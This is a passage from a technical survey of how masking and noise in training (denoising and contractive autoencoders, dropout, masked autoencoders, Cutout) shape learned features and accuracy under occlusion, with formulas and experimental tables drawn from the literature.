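Weight decay, the standard penalty on large weights, suppresses low-variance directions more severely than denoising does. The formulas of Pretorius and colleagues imply that a linear autoencoder with weight decay keeps a fraction 1 − γ/v of a direction with variance v, or nothing if that is negative, where γ is the strength of the decay. At γ = 0.091 it keeps 0.91 of the direction with variance 1, as the denoiser does, but deletes the direction with variance 0.01. To match the denoiser, weight decay would need a different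 strength for each direction.

Nonlinear networks can choose different directions at different pictures. Alain and Bengio show that for weak noise the best reconstruction is

r(x) ≈ x + σ² ∂log p(x)/∂x,

where p(x) is the probability density of the data. The correction moves the input towards more probable pictures. If realistic photographs of cars lie close to a curved surface in the space of all pixel values, a small step along the surface leads to another realistic photograph, and the denoiser has to preserve it in order to tell the two apart. A step off the surface adds something like speckle, and the denoiser removes it. The slopes of r therefore stay close to 1 along the surface and fall below 1 across it.

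### The penalty misses the encoder

A classifier uses the code f(x), but the noise penalty applies to the whole reconstruction, r. By the chain rule, J_r = J_g J_f, so a decoder with small derivatives can offset an encoder with large ones. For example, an encoder could copy a speckle pattern into ten numbers of the code, and the decoder could give them a weight of zero. The reconstruction would not depend on the speckle, and the penalty would be as low as if the encoder had discarded it. But the code would still change with the speckle, and a classifier trained on the code might come to depend on those ten numbers.

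Rifai, Vincent and colleagues (2011), in *Contractive Auto-Encoders*, pointed out this gap and penalized the encoder's own Jacobian instead:

L = reconstruction error + λ‖J_f(x)‖².

The contractive autoencoder trains on clean images, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The encoder could lower the penalty by making all codes tiny, with the decoder enlarging them again. Rifai and colleagues prevented this by making the decoder use the encoder's weights. Their encoder had one layer of units with outputs between 0 and 1, and each unit's slope is proportional to z(1 − z), where z is its output. That factor is 0.25 at z = 0.5 but about 0.05 at z = 0.95, so even a unit with large weights can become insensitive if its output is close to 0 or 1.

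They compared several ways of pretraining a network with 1,000 such units on MNIST's handwritten digits and a greyscale version of CIFAR-10. After pretraining without labels, they measured the average norm of the encoder's Jacobian on held-out pictures. They then fine-tuned each network on labelled data and measured its error on clean test pictures.

| Pretraining | MNIST: Jacobian norm (× 10⁻⁴) | MNIST: test error (%) | Grey CIFAR-10: Jacobian norm (× 10⁻⁵) | Grey CIFAR-10: test error (%) |
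|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractive autoencoder | 0.73 | 1.14 | 2.40 | 47.86 |
| Denoising autoencoder, Gaussian noise | 0.86 | 1.18 | 4.94 | 54.81 |
| Denoising autoencoder, random masking | 7.87 | 1.57 | 4.85 | 49.03 |
| Autoencoder with weight decay | 5.00 | 1.68 | 34.9 | 55.03 |
| Plain autoencoder | 17.5 | 1.78 | 44.9 | 55.47 |

Both kinds of denoising gave a much lower Jacobian norm than plain autoencoding, so in practice some of the penalty does reach the encoder. Rifai and colleagues also report that a lower norm strongly correlates with a lower test error, but there are clear exceptions. On greyscale CIFAR-10, the two denoising autoencoders have almost the same norm, but their errors differ by nearly six percentage points. On MNIST, the masking autoencoder has a higher norm than the one with weight decay and still makes fewer errors. The contractive autoencoder misclassifies 4 fewer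 MNIST digits in 10,000 than the Gaussian denoising autoencoder.

The test pictures were clean, so these errors measure how useful the features are, not accuracy retention. Another test in the same paper comes closer to measuring retention, because its training and test pictures both showed digits on a background of random noise. A stack of two contractive layers had an error of 10.9%, against 10.3% for three layers of masking denoisers and 6.7% for three restricted Boltzmann machines, an older kind of model that also learns without labels. Directly controlling the encoder's slopes therefore gave no advantage on a task full of irrelevant noise.

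Later results on clean MNIST digits were mixed too. Poole, Sohl-Dickstein and Ganguli (2014), in *Analyzing noise in autoencoders and deep networks*, used 2,000 units and counted 149 test errors after contractive pretraining, 145 after denoising and 164 after plain autoencoding. When they switched off hidden units at random during fine-tuning, the contractive network made 109 errors and the denoising network 128. They also found that they could apply the contractive penalty by adding weak Gaussian noise to the weighted sum entering each encoder unit.

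### Random masking spreads reliance

Masking changes a few inputs completely instead of changing all of them slightly. Its effect is easiest to calculate for a linear predictor, which estimates a target y as Σ wᵢxᵢ. Hide each input independently with probability ρ by setting it to zero. The prediction then has mean (1 − ρ) Σ wᵢxᵢ. A single term is wᵢxᵢ with probability 1 − ρ and otherwise 0, so its variance is ρ(1 − ρ)wᵢ²xᵢ². The average squared error is the squared error of the mean prediction plus the variance:

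E[loss] = (y − (1 − ρ) Σ wᵢxᵢ)² + ρ(1 − ρ) Σ wᵢ²xᵢ².

Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues give this formula for a whole dataset in *Dropout* (2014). Dropout, which they introduced, randomly masks units inside a network as well as at its input.

Suppose two features, such as the grille and the badge of a car, both equal 1, and the target is 2. The weights (2, 0) and (1, 1) both predict the target perfectly when nothing is masked. At ρ = 0.5, the masking penalty is 0.25 × 4 = 1 for (2, 0) and 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 for (1, 1). The first term of the loss is 1 in both cases, because masking halves the average prediction, so the full losses are 2 and 1.5. Training with masks therefore favours (1, 1), which uses both features.

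This preference helps when something covers the car. Suppose a classifier assigns the car to a certain make if the prediction exceeds 0.5. With weights (2, 0), it fails whenever the grille is hidden, which happens half the time at ρ = 0.5. With weights (1, 1), it fails only when both the grille and the badge are hidden, which happens a quarter of the time. The gain depends on redundancy, because if only the badge indicated the make, there would be no second feature to share the weight.

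Real occluders hide neighbouring pixels together, so independent masks model them poorly. If the grille and the badge are always hidden or visible together, the penalty becomes ρ(1 − ρ)(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)², which is 1 for both sets of weights, so it no longer favours either set. Masking single pixels may therefore only spread the weight among neighbours. A large mask encourages a model to combine evidence from parts of the picture far enough apart that one mask rarely hides them all.

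Masking also lowers the average prediction, and training compensates with larger weights. In the example, the best weights at ρ = 0.5 are (4/3, 4/3), which predict 2.67 instead of 2 when both features are visible. The usual remedy is to divide the visible inputs by 1 − ρ during training. The mean prediction is then correct and the penalty is

(ρ/(1 − ρ)) Σ wᵢ²xᵢ².

Its strength rises steeply with the masking ratio, from a factor of 0.18 at ρ = 0.15 to 3 at ρ = 0.75.

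Additive Gaussian noise gives a linear predictor the penalty σ² Σ wᵢ², which also favours (1, 1) over (2, 0) but lacks the factor xᵢ² found in the masking penalty. If a model makes a feature ten times larger and its weight ten times smaller, the prediction stays the same and the noise penalty for that feature falls by a factor of 100, because the noise is now smaller relative to the feature. The masking penalty does not change, because masking removes the whole feature whatever its scale.

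Because of the factor xᵢ², a feature also adds nothing to the penalty in examples where it is absent. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, therefore predicted that masking should suit rare but informative features. They simulated data with 50 useful features, each present in 4% of examples, and 1,000 useless features that were always present. With 75 training examples, a logistic classifier trained with masking reached 73% accuracy on test cases that contained a useful feature, compared with 66% for one trained with an ordinary penalty on squared weights. Over all test cases, the gap was smaller, 55% compared with 53%, because most cases contained no useful feature.

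There is no equally simple formula for deep networks. *Convergence Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks under Gaussian Input Masking* (2026) takes a step toward one by analyzing two-layer networks with Gaussian masks instead of masks of zeros and ones. The average loss again splits into a smoothed version of the original loss and a penalty that adapts to the data. Training converges quickly, but only down to an error floor that depends on the variance of the masks.

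### Why an occlusion is not a small perturbation

The slope penalty describes the network only very close to a training picture, and a hedge that hides part of the picture moves it much further away. If a photograph consists of 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1, and the hedge hides a quarter of them, changing each by about 0.3, the photograph moves a distance of 0.3 × √37,632 ≈ 58. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 moves it about 39, but spreads this movement across 150,528 directions, so the noise typically moves the photograph only 0.1 along the direction in which the hedge moves it.

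A unit with a small slope at the starting point can still change a lot further on. Consider a unit with the output z = 1/(1 + e^(−20(x − 0.5))). Its slope at x = 0 is 0.0009, so if an occluder changes x from 0 to 1, a straight-line estimate predicts that z will rise by 0.0009, but it actually rises from nearly 0 to nearly 1. The contractive autoencoder could fail in this way, since 86% of its units on MNIST were close to one end of their range.

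Rifai, Muller and colleagues (2011), in *Learning invariant features through local space contraction*, measured how sensitive the code is at different distances from the data. They moved held-out pictures a set distance in random directions and divided the shift in the code by the shift in the input. For the contractive autoencoder, this ratio was lowest near the original pictures and rose with distance, falling again only beyond roughly the largest distance between two training examples. *Higher Order Contractive auto-encoder* (VideoLectures, 2011) proposes also penalizing the encoder's second derivatives, so that its slopes stay small over a greater distance.

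Recent papers still extend the weak-noise argument to masks. In *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models*, Fumero, Moschella and colleagues (2025) argue that masking in MAE penalizes sensitivity along the directions in which the masks change the picture, though they describe the effect as local. *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (2026) applies a second-order expansion to impulse noise, which destroys individual pixels, and concludes that training favours large-scale features over fine detail. This is plausible, but an expansion around the clean picture cannot establish it for such large damage.

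Alain and Bengio's weak-noise approximation can fail badly even for a linear denoiser. For Gaussian data with variance v, it multiplies the input by 1 − σ²/v. With σ² = 0.1, this factor is 0.90 in a direction with variance 1, close to the exact value of 0.91. In a direction with variance 0.01, the factor is −9, while the exact value is 0.09. The approximation is therefore accurate only when the noise variance is small compared with the data variance in each direction, so directions in which the data hardly vary require extremely weak noise.

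Alain and Bengio call their reliance on vanishing noise "troubling" and list masking among the cases still to be covered. They also found that denoisers trained with very weak noise behaved erratically away from the data, because too few training examples fell there. Stronger noise usually fixed this.

Part of their analysis shows that, at any noise level, the best reconstruction under squared error is an average of the possible clean pictures, weighted by probability. The same is true for a masked region. When a large mask hides a car's wheel, the best reconstruction therefore depends on what the visible part of the car reveals about the wheel.

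## Theory: what a model learns by predicting hidden parts

A network that has to predict a car's hidden wheel can use only what the wheel has in common with the visible part of the car, such as the make or the direction of the light. An ordinary autoencoder is shown the wheel it has to reproduce, so its training favours the features that vary most, whether or not they are shared. Medina Moreira, Bardone and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Hidden Advantage of Mask Resampling*, prove this difference for a model simple enough to analyze exactly.

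### Shared structure and private noise

In their data model, each example is a list of d numbers:

xᵢ = √(β/d) λuᵢ + √γᵢ zᵢ.

The quantity λ varies between examples, as the size of a car varies between photographs. The fixed value uᵢ sets how strongly λ affects the i-th number, and β sets the strength of the signal. The second term is noise, where zᵢ is drawn independently for each number with variance 1, and γᵢ is the variance of the noise, which differs between numbers. A classifier later has to tell whether λ is positive or negative, so a useful encoder has weights that point roughly along u.

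The autoencoder has a single hidden unit. It computes a weighted sum of the visible numbers, then multiplies that sum by the same weights to predict the hidden ones. Let r be the direction of the weights, a vector of length 1, and Σ the covariance matrix of the data. For a linear unit, the loss contains a reward for some directions over others:

unmasked reward = rᵀΣr

masked reward = ρ(1 − ρ) rᵀ(Σ − diag Σ)r

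Unmasked reconstruction rewards all the variance along r, so it picks the same direction as principal component analysis (PCA), the standard method for finding the direction in which data vary most. The masked reward includes only the covariances between different numbers. It leaves out diag Σ, the variances of the individual numbers, because a hidden number cannot help to predict itself. The factor ρ(1 − ρ) is the probability that, of two given numbers, the first is hidden and the second is visible.

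Suppose there are three numbers. The first two have variance 1 and covariance 0.8, and the third has variance 4 and is independent of both.

| Direction r | Unmasked reward | Masked reward at ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0)/√2, what the first two share | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| (1, −1, 0)/√2, how the first two differ | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| (0, 0, 1), the third number alone | 4 | 0 |

Unmasked reconstruction picks the third number, which is unrelated to anything else. Masked reconstruction picks the shared direction.

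The full masked loss also has a noise penalty, which grows with the variance of the visible numbers the network predicts from. When the weights are the best size, the shared direction lowers the loss by 0.32 at ρ = 0.5. If a tenth of the squared weight moves to the third number, the reward falls by only 10%, but the reduction in the loss falls by more than half, to 0.15. Most of this drop comes from the third number's noise, which now enters the predictions of the other two.

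The theorem covers noise variances that average 1 and stay above some positive minimum, and whose squares have a finite average. With enough training examples per number, every best solution of the masked linear autoencoder has a cosine with u above some positive constant, however large d becomes. If the variances also have no upper limit, the cosine for PCA shrinks to zero as d grows, however many examples there are per number. PCA's cosine also shrinks to zero for some distributions with an upper limit.

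The proof guarantees only very weak constants. For one noise distribution with β = 1 and ρ = 0.5, it guarantees a cosine of at least 0.018 from 30,000 examples per number. In simulations with 2,000 numbers per example, masking recovered the feature with only eight examples per number.

Masking has an advantage here because the noise is unequal. When all the γᵢ are equal, Medina Moreira and colleagues predict that masking and PCA need the same amount of data and find u equally well. Another remedy for unequal noise is to divide each number by its standard deviation before PCA. This generally came closer to u than masking did, although masking beat two other corrected forms of PCA. In the three-number example, the division lowers the third variance from 4 to 1, and PCA then finds the shared direction, which has a variance of 1.8.

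### A useful feature can be unstable

An encoder can learn a useful feature and still fail to preserve it when something covers part of a test picture. In the same example, masking favours the encoder z = (x₁ + x₂)/√2. For the input (1, 1, 0), z is 1.41, but it drops to 0.71 if an occluder sets the second number to zero. Unmasked reconstruction favours z = x₃, a useless encoder that is more stable against this occlusion because its output does not depend on the first two numbers.

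Whether the useful encoder keeps its accuracy under occlusion depends on the classifier. The occlusion changes the classifier's answer when the boundary is at z = 1, but not when it is at z = 0. The theorem covers only which feature pretraining finds. Medina Moreira and colleagues also tested all their trained models on whole inputs, so their experiments measure how useful the features are, but not whether the representations stay stable or the models stay accurate when inputs are occluded.

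### Reusing masks and drawing new ones

The second part of their theory asks how much it matters that training draws a new mask each time it shows an example. Suppose each example instead has K fixed masks, which training reuses. For weak signals, the number of training examples per number needed to start recovering u is approximately

(κ/β²) [1 + (1/K)(1/(2ρ(1 − ρ)) − 1)],

where κ is the average of γᵢ². Medina Moreira and colleagues derived this with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, and simulations support the predicted order.

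At ρ = 0.5 the bracket is 1 + 1/K, so training with one fixed mask requires twice as many examples as using a new mask every time, and training with ten fixed masks requires 1.1 times as many. At ρ = 0.75 the factors are 2.67 for one mask and 1.17 for ten. Reusing masks increases the number of examples needed most at extreme ratios, where each mask leaves few numbers visible or few to predict.

With stronger signals, new masks can also help by letting the network favour the less noisy numbers from the start. The paper compares three noise distributions with the same average and average square, at β = 1.5 and ρ = 0.95. Training with one fixed mask requires 2.28 examples per number for all three, while training with new masks requires between 0.44 and 0.55.

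Ordinary image training partly conceals this effect because random crops and flips shift the picture under the mask, so even a fixed mask hides different content each time. Medina Moreira and colleagues therefore turned both off. In a small convolutional autoencoder trained on CIFAR-10, linear probe accuracy generally rose with K and approached the result for new masks.

They also trained a ViT-Base encoder for 100 epochs (passes through the data) on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. At ρ = 0.75, a linear probe reached 25.3% with one fixed mask per picture and 40.0% with new masks, in a single run of each. Restoring crops and flips narrowed the gap considerably, mainly by improving the result for fixed masks. The accuracies were low partly because training was short. Longer pretraining and a longer probe schedule raised the result for new masks to 61.5%.

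Without masking, the probe's top five predictions from the same encoder included the correct class for at most 39.0% of pictures, compared with 68.8% with new masks. The probe's accuracy peaked after six epochs of unmasked training and then fell, even though reconstructions of held-out pictures kept improving. This agrees with the first part of the theory, because the encoder was evidently learning to reproduce variation that did not help to identify the class.

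A trial with BERT-Medium, a small version of BERT, hid 15% of the word pieces in each text. The average score on eight language tasks from the GLUE benchmark was 62.7 with one mask per text, 65.8 with ten and 66.4 with new masks. Most of the gain came from the first ten masks. The formula also shows diminishing returns, but it was made for a far simpler model, so its numbers may not apply to BERT.

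### Rewriting the masked autoencoder as a comparison of two halves

Kong and Zhang argue more directly that masked pretraining makes codes stable under occlusion. Let x₁ be the visible patches of a picture and x₂ the hidden ones. Their argument has three steps:

1. The masked autoencoder minimizes L = ‖g(f(x₁)) − x₂‖² on the hidden patches.
2. Suppose the encoder loses almost nothing. Some second decoder, g′, can then restore the hidden patches from their own code, so g′(f(x₂)) ≈ x₂.
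3. Substituting this for x₂ gives L ≈ ‖g(f(x₁)) − g′(f(x₂))‖².

The last expression resembles the loss of a joint-embedding method, which trains an encoder to give similar codes to two altered copies of a picture. Here the two copies are complementary halves of one picture, and the decoders are part of the distance measure. Kong and Zhang conclude that MAE learns features invariant to occlusion.

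The justification for the second step is that a code is typically much larger than its input. In ViT-Base, a patch and its code are the same size, so the full list of patch codes could still hold all the information in the picture. But the classifier uses the average of those codes, which is only 768 numbers for the whole picture, so an argument that requires a lossless list of codes does not necessarily apply.

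The third step has a more serious gap, because two decoders can produce the same output from different codes. For example, an encoder that copies its input loses no information, so g′ has nothing to reconstruct and the rewritten loss exactly equals the original. If g is powerful enough to fill in all the hidden parts, the loss can be as low as with any other encoder, even though the two codes are just two different sets of patches.

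Lossless encoding even works against invariance. If f(x₁) and f(x₂) were equal and both lossless, each half of the picture would completely determine the other, and a visible bonnet would reveal every scratch on a hidden door. MAE's small decoder probably forces the encoder to do much of the prediction, which could make its codes more stable, but this has to be measured because it can't be derived from the algebra alone.

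Kong and Zhang used CKA to measure how similar an encoder's representations of whole images were to its representations of the same images with 10 to 90% of the patches removed, at every block of the encoder. The similarity was high throughout for MAE. It was lower for an encoder trained on labels and for one trained with MoCo v3, a contrastive method that uses crops and colour changes, especially when many patches were missing. Fine-tuning reduced MAE's similarity, but it stayed above that of a network trained from scratch.

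This experiment is the most directly relevant of theirs to stability, but it has two limitations. It removed patches, as MAE's training does, and did not replace them with misleading objects. A high CKA also does not guarantee that a classifier trained on whole images will work on masked ones.

### Is it the mask or the loss?

If masking is what matters, other losses should work as well. To test this, Kong and Zhang replaced pixel reconstruction with C-MAE's contrastive loss and, separately, with BYOL's loss, which matches codes without comparing them to those of other pictures. They pretrained each model on ImageNet for 100 epochs and fine-tuned it for another 100.

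| Pretraining | Linear probe (%) | Fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | not reported | 80.9 |
| MAE | 54.5 | 83.1 |
| C-MAE | 41.1 | 82.9 |
| C-MAE without mask tokens | 56.2 | 82.6 |
| C-MAE with BYOL's loss | 26.9 | 82.8 |

After fine-tuning, the loss made little difference. MAE gained 2.2 percentage points over training from scratch, and C-MAE gained 2.0. With 400 epochs of pretraining, their fine-tuned scores were 83.2% and 83.1%, but probe scores ranged from 27% to 56%. Kong and Zhang attribute C-MAE's low probe score mainly to its mask tokens, which also lowered MAE's probe score when He and colleagues tried them. The loss can therefore be replaced when the model will be fine-tuned on a large labelled dataset, but these results give less support for replacing it when the encoder stays frozen.

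R-MAE is a version of MAE trained on a relaxed form of the rewritten loss. The network learns to match the two halves and, at the same time, to restore the second half from its own code. R-MAE reached 82.7% after fine-tuning, so the two-halves objective can train a good encoder, but this does not show that an ordinary MAE encoder is nearly lossless.

In their most surprising experiment, they pretrained MAE on a single image for five epochs, with strong augmentation to limit memorization. Fine-tuning on all of ImageNet then gave 82.3% accuracy, nearly two thirds of the gain from pretraining on the full dataset. Pretraining on 1,000 images did no better, at 82.2%.

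A network can learn little from one image about what a thousand classes look like. Even after pretraining on 1,000 images, MAE scored 13.8% with a linear probe, compared with 6.1% for random weights and 37.3% for MoCo v3. After fine-tuning, MAE scored higher, with 82.2% against 79.2% for MoCo v3. Kong and Zhang suggest that masking teaches a kind of occlusion invariance that hardly depends on the content of the images. That is possible, but accuracy on whole images cannot distinguish it from other benefits, such as weights that are easier to train.

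### Different pictures with the same hidden part

*How Mask Matters* (Zhang, Wang and Wang, 2022) connects masking with contrastive learning using pairs of different pictures. Suppose photographs of two cars differ only in the bonnet, and a mask hides everything else. The network has to predict the same hidden patches from two different bonnets. If each prediction is within a distance δ of the correct answer, the two predictions are at most 2δ apart.

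Their theorem extends this idea to averages over a dataset. Let h(x₁) = g(f(x₁)) be the prediction, scaled to length 1, and let x₁⁺ be another visible part that goes with the same hidden part. Then

L ≥ −½ E[h(x₁)ᵀh(x₁⁺)] − ε + constant,

where ε is the error that remains when the best matching encoder and the same decoder reproduce an input they can see. If ε is small, a low loss forces the predictions for such pairs to be similar.

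The 2022 paper assumes a small ε for every non-degenerate decoder, which raises the same question as Kong and Zhang's lossless encoder. An extended version, *A Theoretical Framework for Masked Pretraining (MPT)* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), instead defines ε separately for each decoder and notes that it need not be small.

The theorem also concerns predictions, whereas a classifier uses codes. To extend the result to codes, both papers assume that the decoder never stretches or shrinks the squared distance between two codes by more than a factor L (here a number, not the loss). No L satisfies this assumption if the decoder ignores some of the numbers in the code, as in the gap that Rifai and colleagues found in denoising autoencoders.

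Two different masks on the same photograph leave different patches to predict, so they form one of the theorem's exact pairs only if the photograph contains repeated patches. All other exact pairs come from different photographs. Making the codes in these pairs similar should help to group pictures by class, but it does not necessarily keep a car's code the same when a hedge hides different parts of the car.

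In 2026, Zhang and colleagues used a looser criterion for measurements on real pictures, linking two visible parts according to how many hidden patches they share. Two random masks at ρ = 0.75 share three quarters of their hidden patches on average, so differently masked copies of one photograph would be strongly linked. The proof, however, relies on exact matches.

### Codes that use too few dimensions

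When Zhang and colleagues trained MAE on ImageNet-100 without masking, linear-probe accuracy fell from 61.2% to 17.4%. Even with masking, the learned representations occupied fewer and fewer dimensions during training, a problem known as dimensional collapse.

A model can reconstruct hidden patches perfectly and still learn a representation that a linear classifier cannot separate into classes. Suppose every picture consists of one patch repeated many times, with a different patch for each picture. Any visible patch then identifies the picture, so the encoder can give each picture a single number and the decoder can use that number to look up the hidden patches. Masking does not change the number, and the reconstruction is perfect. But a linear classifier can only divide the number line into one interval per class, so it fails if the numbers for cars and vans alternate.

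The proposed remedy penalizes the squared dot product of the codes of unrelated pictures, which pushes the codes towards perpendicular directions. With ViT-Base, the penalty raised linear-probe accuracy from 61.2 to 67.5% on ImageNet-100 and from 55.4 to 58.5% on the full ImageNet. Fine-tuned accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed, at 82.9 and 83.0%. The 2026 paper reports that the penalty also improved linear-probe accuracy on every type of corruption in ImageNet-C.

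A second change gives more weight to patches that the network reconstructs badly, because these may link pictures that are otherwise hard to bring together. It raised ImageNet accuracy from 55.4 to 58.6% and average accuracy on ImageNet-C from 15.0 to 22.2%, so the share of clean accuracy retained rose from 27 to 38%. Accuracy improved much more on pictures with altered brightness (from 28.5 to 46.4%) than on those with impulse noise (from 8.8 to 9.8%). The experiment measures retained accuracy directly, but ImageNet-C contains no occluding objects, and the results do not establish that the theory explains the gain.

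The 2026 paper also proves an upper limit on classification error after pretraining with the penalty. The limit applies to a majority vote over many masked copies of a picture. The proof first bounds the error on a single masked copy, so in principle it guarantees accuracy when patches are missing, but the limit is too loose to use in practice. One of its terms is 80 times the share of masked copies that no longer show the right class, so the limit exceeds 100% once that share reaches 1.25%.

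### What the visible and hidden parts share

In *Understanding Masked Autoencoders via Hierarchical Latent Variable Models*, Kong, Ma and colleagues (2023) ask what information passes from the visible part of an image to the hidden part. They treat the image as the product of a hierarchy of latent variables. For example, the make of a car might determine the shape of its body, which determines the shape of its wheels. Each level adds new details, such as texture and contrast, until the pixels are complete.

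The first theorem states that, for each mask, a unique smallest set of variables in this hierarchy, c, accounts for everything the visible and hidden parts have in common. The second states that the MAE encoder recovers all of c, and nothing else, from the visible part. The encoder's output is h(c), where the function h gives different values of c different codes.

This implies that, for a given mask, details that belong only to the visible part, such as a scratch on the bonnet, don't affect the code. But both c and h may change with the mask, so the code can differ from one mask to another even when it holds the same information under each. For example, an encoder that returned c when the left half was missing and −c when the right half was missing would satisfy the theorem for both masks. A classifier trained on codes from the first mask could then fail on codes from the second.

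The theorems also require every step of the hierarchy to be invertible, so that the variables above each block of pixels can be recovered from that block. A car's make can't be identified from a patch of plain door paint, so real photographs satisfy this condition only roughly, if at all.

If the hierarchy is right, high-level variables, such as the make, should matter most at intermediate masking ratios. When a mask hides only one small patch, the network can predict it from the texture and edges it shares with its visible neighbours alone. When only one small patch is visible, it again shares mostly texture and edges with the hidden part. Kong and colleagues pretrained ViT-Base at ratios from 0.1 to 0.9 and report that the representations learned at 0.9 had properties similar to those learned at 0.1.

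Under the contrastive theory, an intermediate masking ratio is also best, but for a different reason. Hiding more of each picture makes the visible parts of different cars look more alike, which links more pictures of the same class, but hiding too much also links pictures of different classes, such as cars and vans. In a simplified model with two classes, Zhang and colleagues prove that their upper bound on the error is lowest at some ratio between 0.5 and 1.

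To estimate that ratio for real pictures, they measured both effects on 2,000 ImageNet-100 images, with five masks applied to each. The weighted sum of the two effects was lowest at a ratio of about 0.8, close to the 0.75 that He and colleagues chose by experiment. The agreement is encouraging but not strong evidence for the theory, because the weights come from the same loose limit on the error, and different weights could move the minimum.

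## Controlled experiments: effect on classification accuracy

If hiding parts of the input leads to more useful features, a network trained on partly hidden images should classify even whole images more accurately than an otherwise identical network trained on whole ones. Researchers have often run this comparison, both with and without labels. The gains are usually small and depend heavily on the rest of the training procedure.

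### Cutout on small pictures

DeVries and Taylor tested Cutout on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, a ten-class dataset from which they used only the 5,000 labelled training pictures. They trained ResNet-18 (a smaller relative of ResNet-50) and WideResNet (a variant with wider layers), each with and without standard augmentation (random shifts and mirroring). The table gives the percentage of test pictures misclassified, averaged over five runs.

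| Network and dataset | No other augmentation: without Cutout | No other augmentation: with Cutout | Standard augmentation: without Cutout | Standard augmentation: with Cutout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 10.63 | 9.31 | 4.72 | 3.99 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 6.97 | 5.54 | 3.87 | 3.08 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 36.68 | 34.98 | 22.46 | 21.96 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 26.06 | 23.94 | 18.80 | 18.41 |
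| WideResNet, STL-10 | 23.48 | 20.77 | 14.21 | 12.74 |

Cutout lowered the error in all ten comparisons. On CIFAR-100, however, standard augmentation reduced cutout's benefit for WideResNet from 2.1 percentage points to 0.4, so the two techniques seem to have partly the same effect there. Cutout also helped when data was plentiful, lowering the error from 1.60% to 1.30% on the Street View House Numbers dataset, which has about 600,000 training images.

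As the masked square grew, accuracy on held-out images rose, then fell, eventually dropping below that of a network trained without masking. The best size was smaller for CIFAR-100 than for CIFAR-10. DeVries and Taylor suggest that telling similar classes apart depends on small details, for which the surrounding context is a poor substitute. CIFAR-100, for example, has five classes of tree.

They also compared how strongly the units of two ResNet-18 networks, one trained with Cutout and one without, responded to test pictures. In the deeper layers, Cutout spread the response over more units, which they take as a sign that the network uses a wider variety of features. This agrees with the calculation that random masking favours relying on several clues rather than one. However, a unit can respond to a picture without affecting the network's answer.

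*Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning* reproduced the CIFAR-10 improvement. Cutout raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 95.16% to 96.05%, a slightly larger gain than the original one. The evidence on CIFAR-100 is less clear. In *An Empirical Evaluation on Robustness and Uncertainty of Regularization Methods*, Chun, Oh and colleagues (2020) trained PyramidNet-200, a much deeper network, and combined Cutout with label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability to the wrong classes, and ShakeDrop, which randomly disturbs the layers during training.

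| Other techniques | Error without Cutout (%) | Error with Cutout (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.45 | 16.53 |
| Label smoothing | 16.73 | 15.61 |
| ShakeDrop | 15.08 | 15.91 |
| Both | 15.05 | 13.49 |

Cutout helped only in combination with label smoothing. Chun and colleagues do not report the variation between runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance, but a gain of 1.6 points in one setting and a loss of 0.8 in another make it hard to generalize about Cutout's effect.

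### ImageNet and the paired copy

Results for Cutout conflict on ImageNet, whose pictures are larger and more varied. *DropBlock* (2018), which proposes hiding blocks of a network's feature maps instead of blocks of the picture, reports that Cutout barely changed a ResNet-50's accuracy, which was 76.51% without it and 76.52% with it. Yun and colleagues found that Cutout raised the accuracy of the same type of network from 76.32% to 77.07%.

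Fong and Vedaldi found that training on paired batches, which contain each picture once whole and once with holes, also raised accuracy on ordinary test pictures. They therefore rejected one possible explanation for the failures, that occlusion augmentation helps networks recognise occluded objects but ImageNet's test pictures contain too few of them for this to matter.

A network trained this way processes every picture twice per step, which might improve accuracy even without holes. Fong and Vedaldi therefore trained a control network on doubled batches in which both copies of each picture were intact. The next table compares the accuracy of normal batches, the control and the best Hide-and-Seek setting. Most figures are averages over three runs. The VGG networks are older convolutional designs, and VGG16-BN adds batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's outputs.

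| Network | Normal batch (%) | Doubled batch, no holes (%) | Doubled batch, holes in one copy (%) | Gain from holes (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.39 | 57.34 | 57.36 | 0.02 |
| VGG16 | 71.75 | 72.37 | 72.41 | 0.04 |
| VGG16-BN | 74.11 | 74.95 | 75.02 | 0.07 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.40 | 76.40 | 77.02 | 0.62 |

The control showed that doubling the batch, without adding holes, accounts for nearly all of AlexNet's gain of almost one point. Doubling alone didn't change ResNet-50's accuracy, so neither repetition nor batch size explains its 0.62-point gain. The typical standard deviation between runs was 0.14 points, which makes the other three gains indistinguishable from zero.

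Doubling probably helps because of dropout, which AlexNet and the VGG networks use and ResNet-50 does not. Without dropout, two identical copies have the same average gradient as one. Dropout switches off different units for each copy, so the network effectively trains on two different versions of the picture.

ResNet-50 did slightly better still with Cutout. Fong and Vedaldi tried one to eight squares per picture in three sizes, and the best setting, six 84-pixel squares, reached 77.25%. That figure is the best of 15 single runs, so it is probably inflated by luck. But 14 of the 15 runs beat the control, and their average was 76.87%, a gain of about 0.5 points. Because the squares can overlap and extend past the picture's edges, the six hide about half of the picture on average, as does the best Hide-and-Seek setting. For AlexNet, only one of the 15 settings beat the control, by 0.15 points.

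Fong and Vedaldi conclude that a network needs enough capacity to benefit from occlusion. The best fraction of the picture to hide rose from 10% for AlexNet to 50% for ResNet-50, but capacity can't mean the number of parameters here, because AlexNet has more than twice as many as ResNet-50. They also suggest that the best fraction indicates how much occlusion a network can handle at test time, but they didn't measure this, because they tested only on whole pictures.

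### Does every occluded picture need a whole partner?

When Fong and Vedaldi removed the second copy and occluded some images while leaving others whole, ResNet-50 was almost always less accurate than the baseline. They varied the share of whole images from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. Even leaving half of the images whole did not help, and neither did further training on whole images afterwards.

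Their last experiments weaken the case for pairing occluded pictures with whole ones. Batch augmentation, an existing technique, crops each copy separately, so the copies differ even without holes. For ResNet-50 it produced these accuracies:

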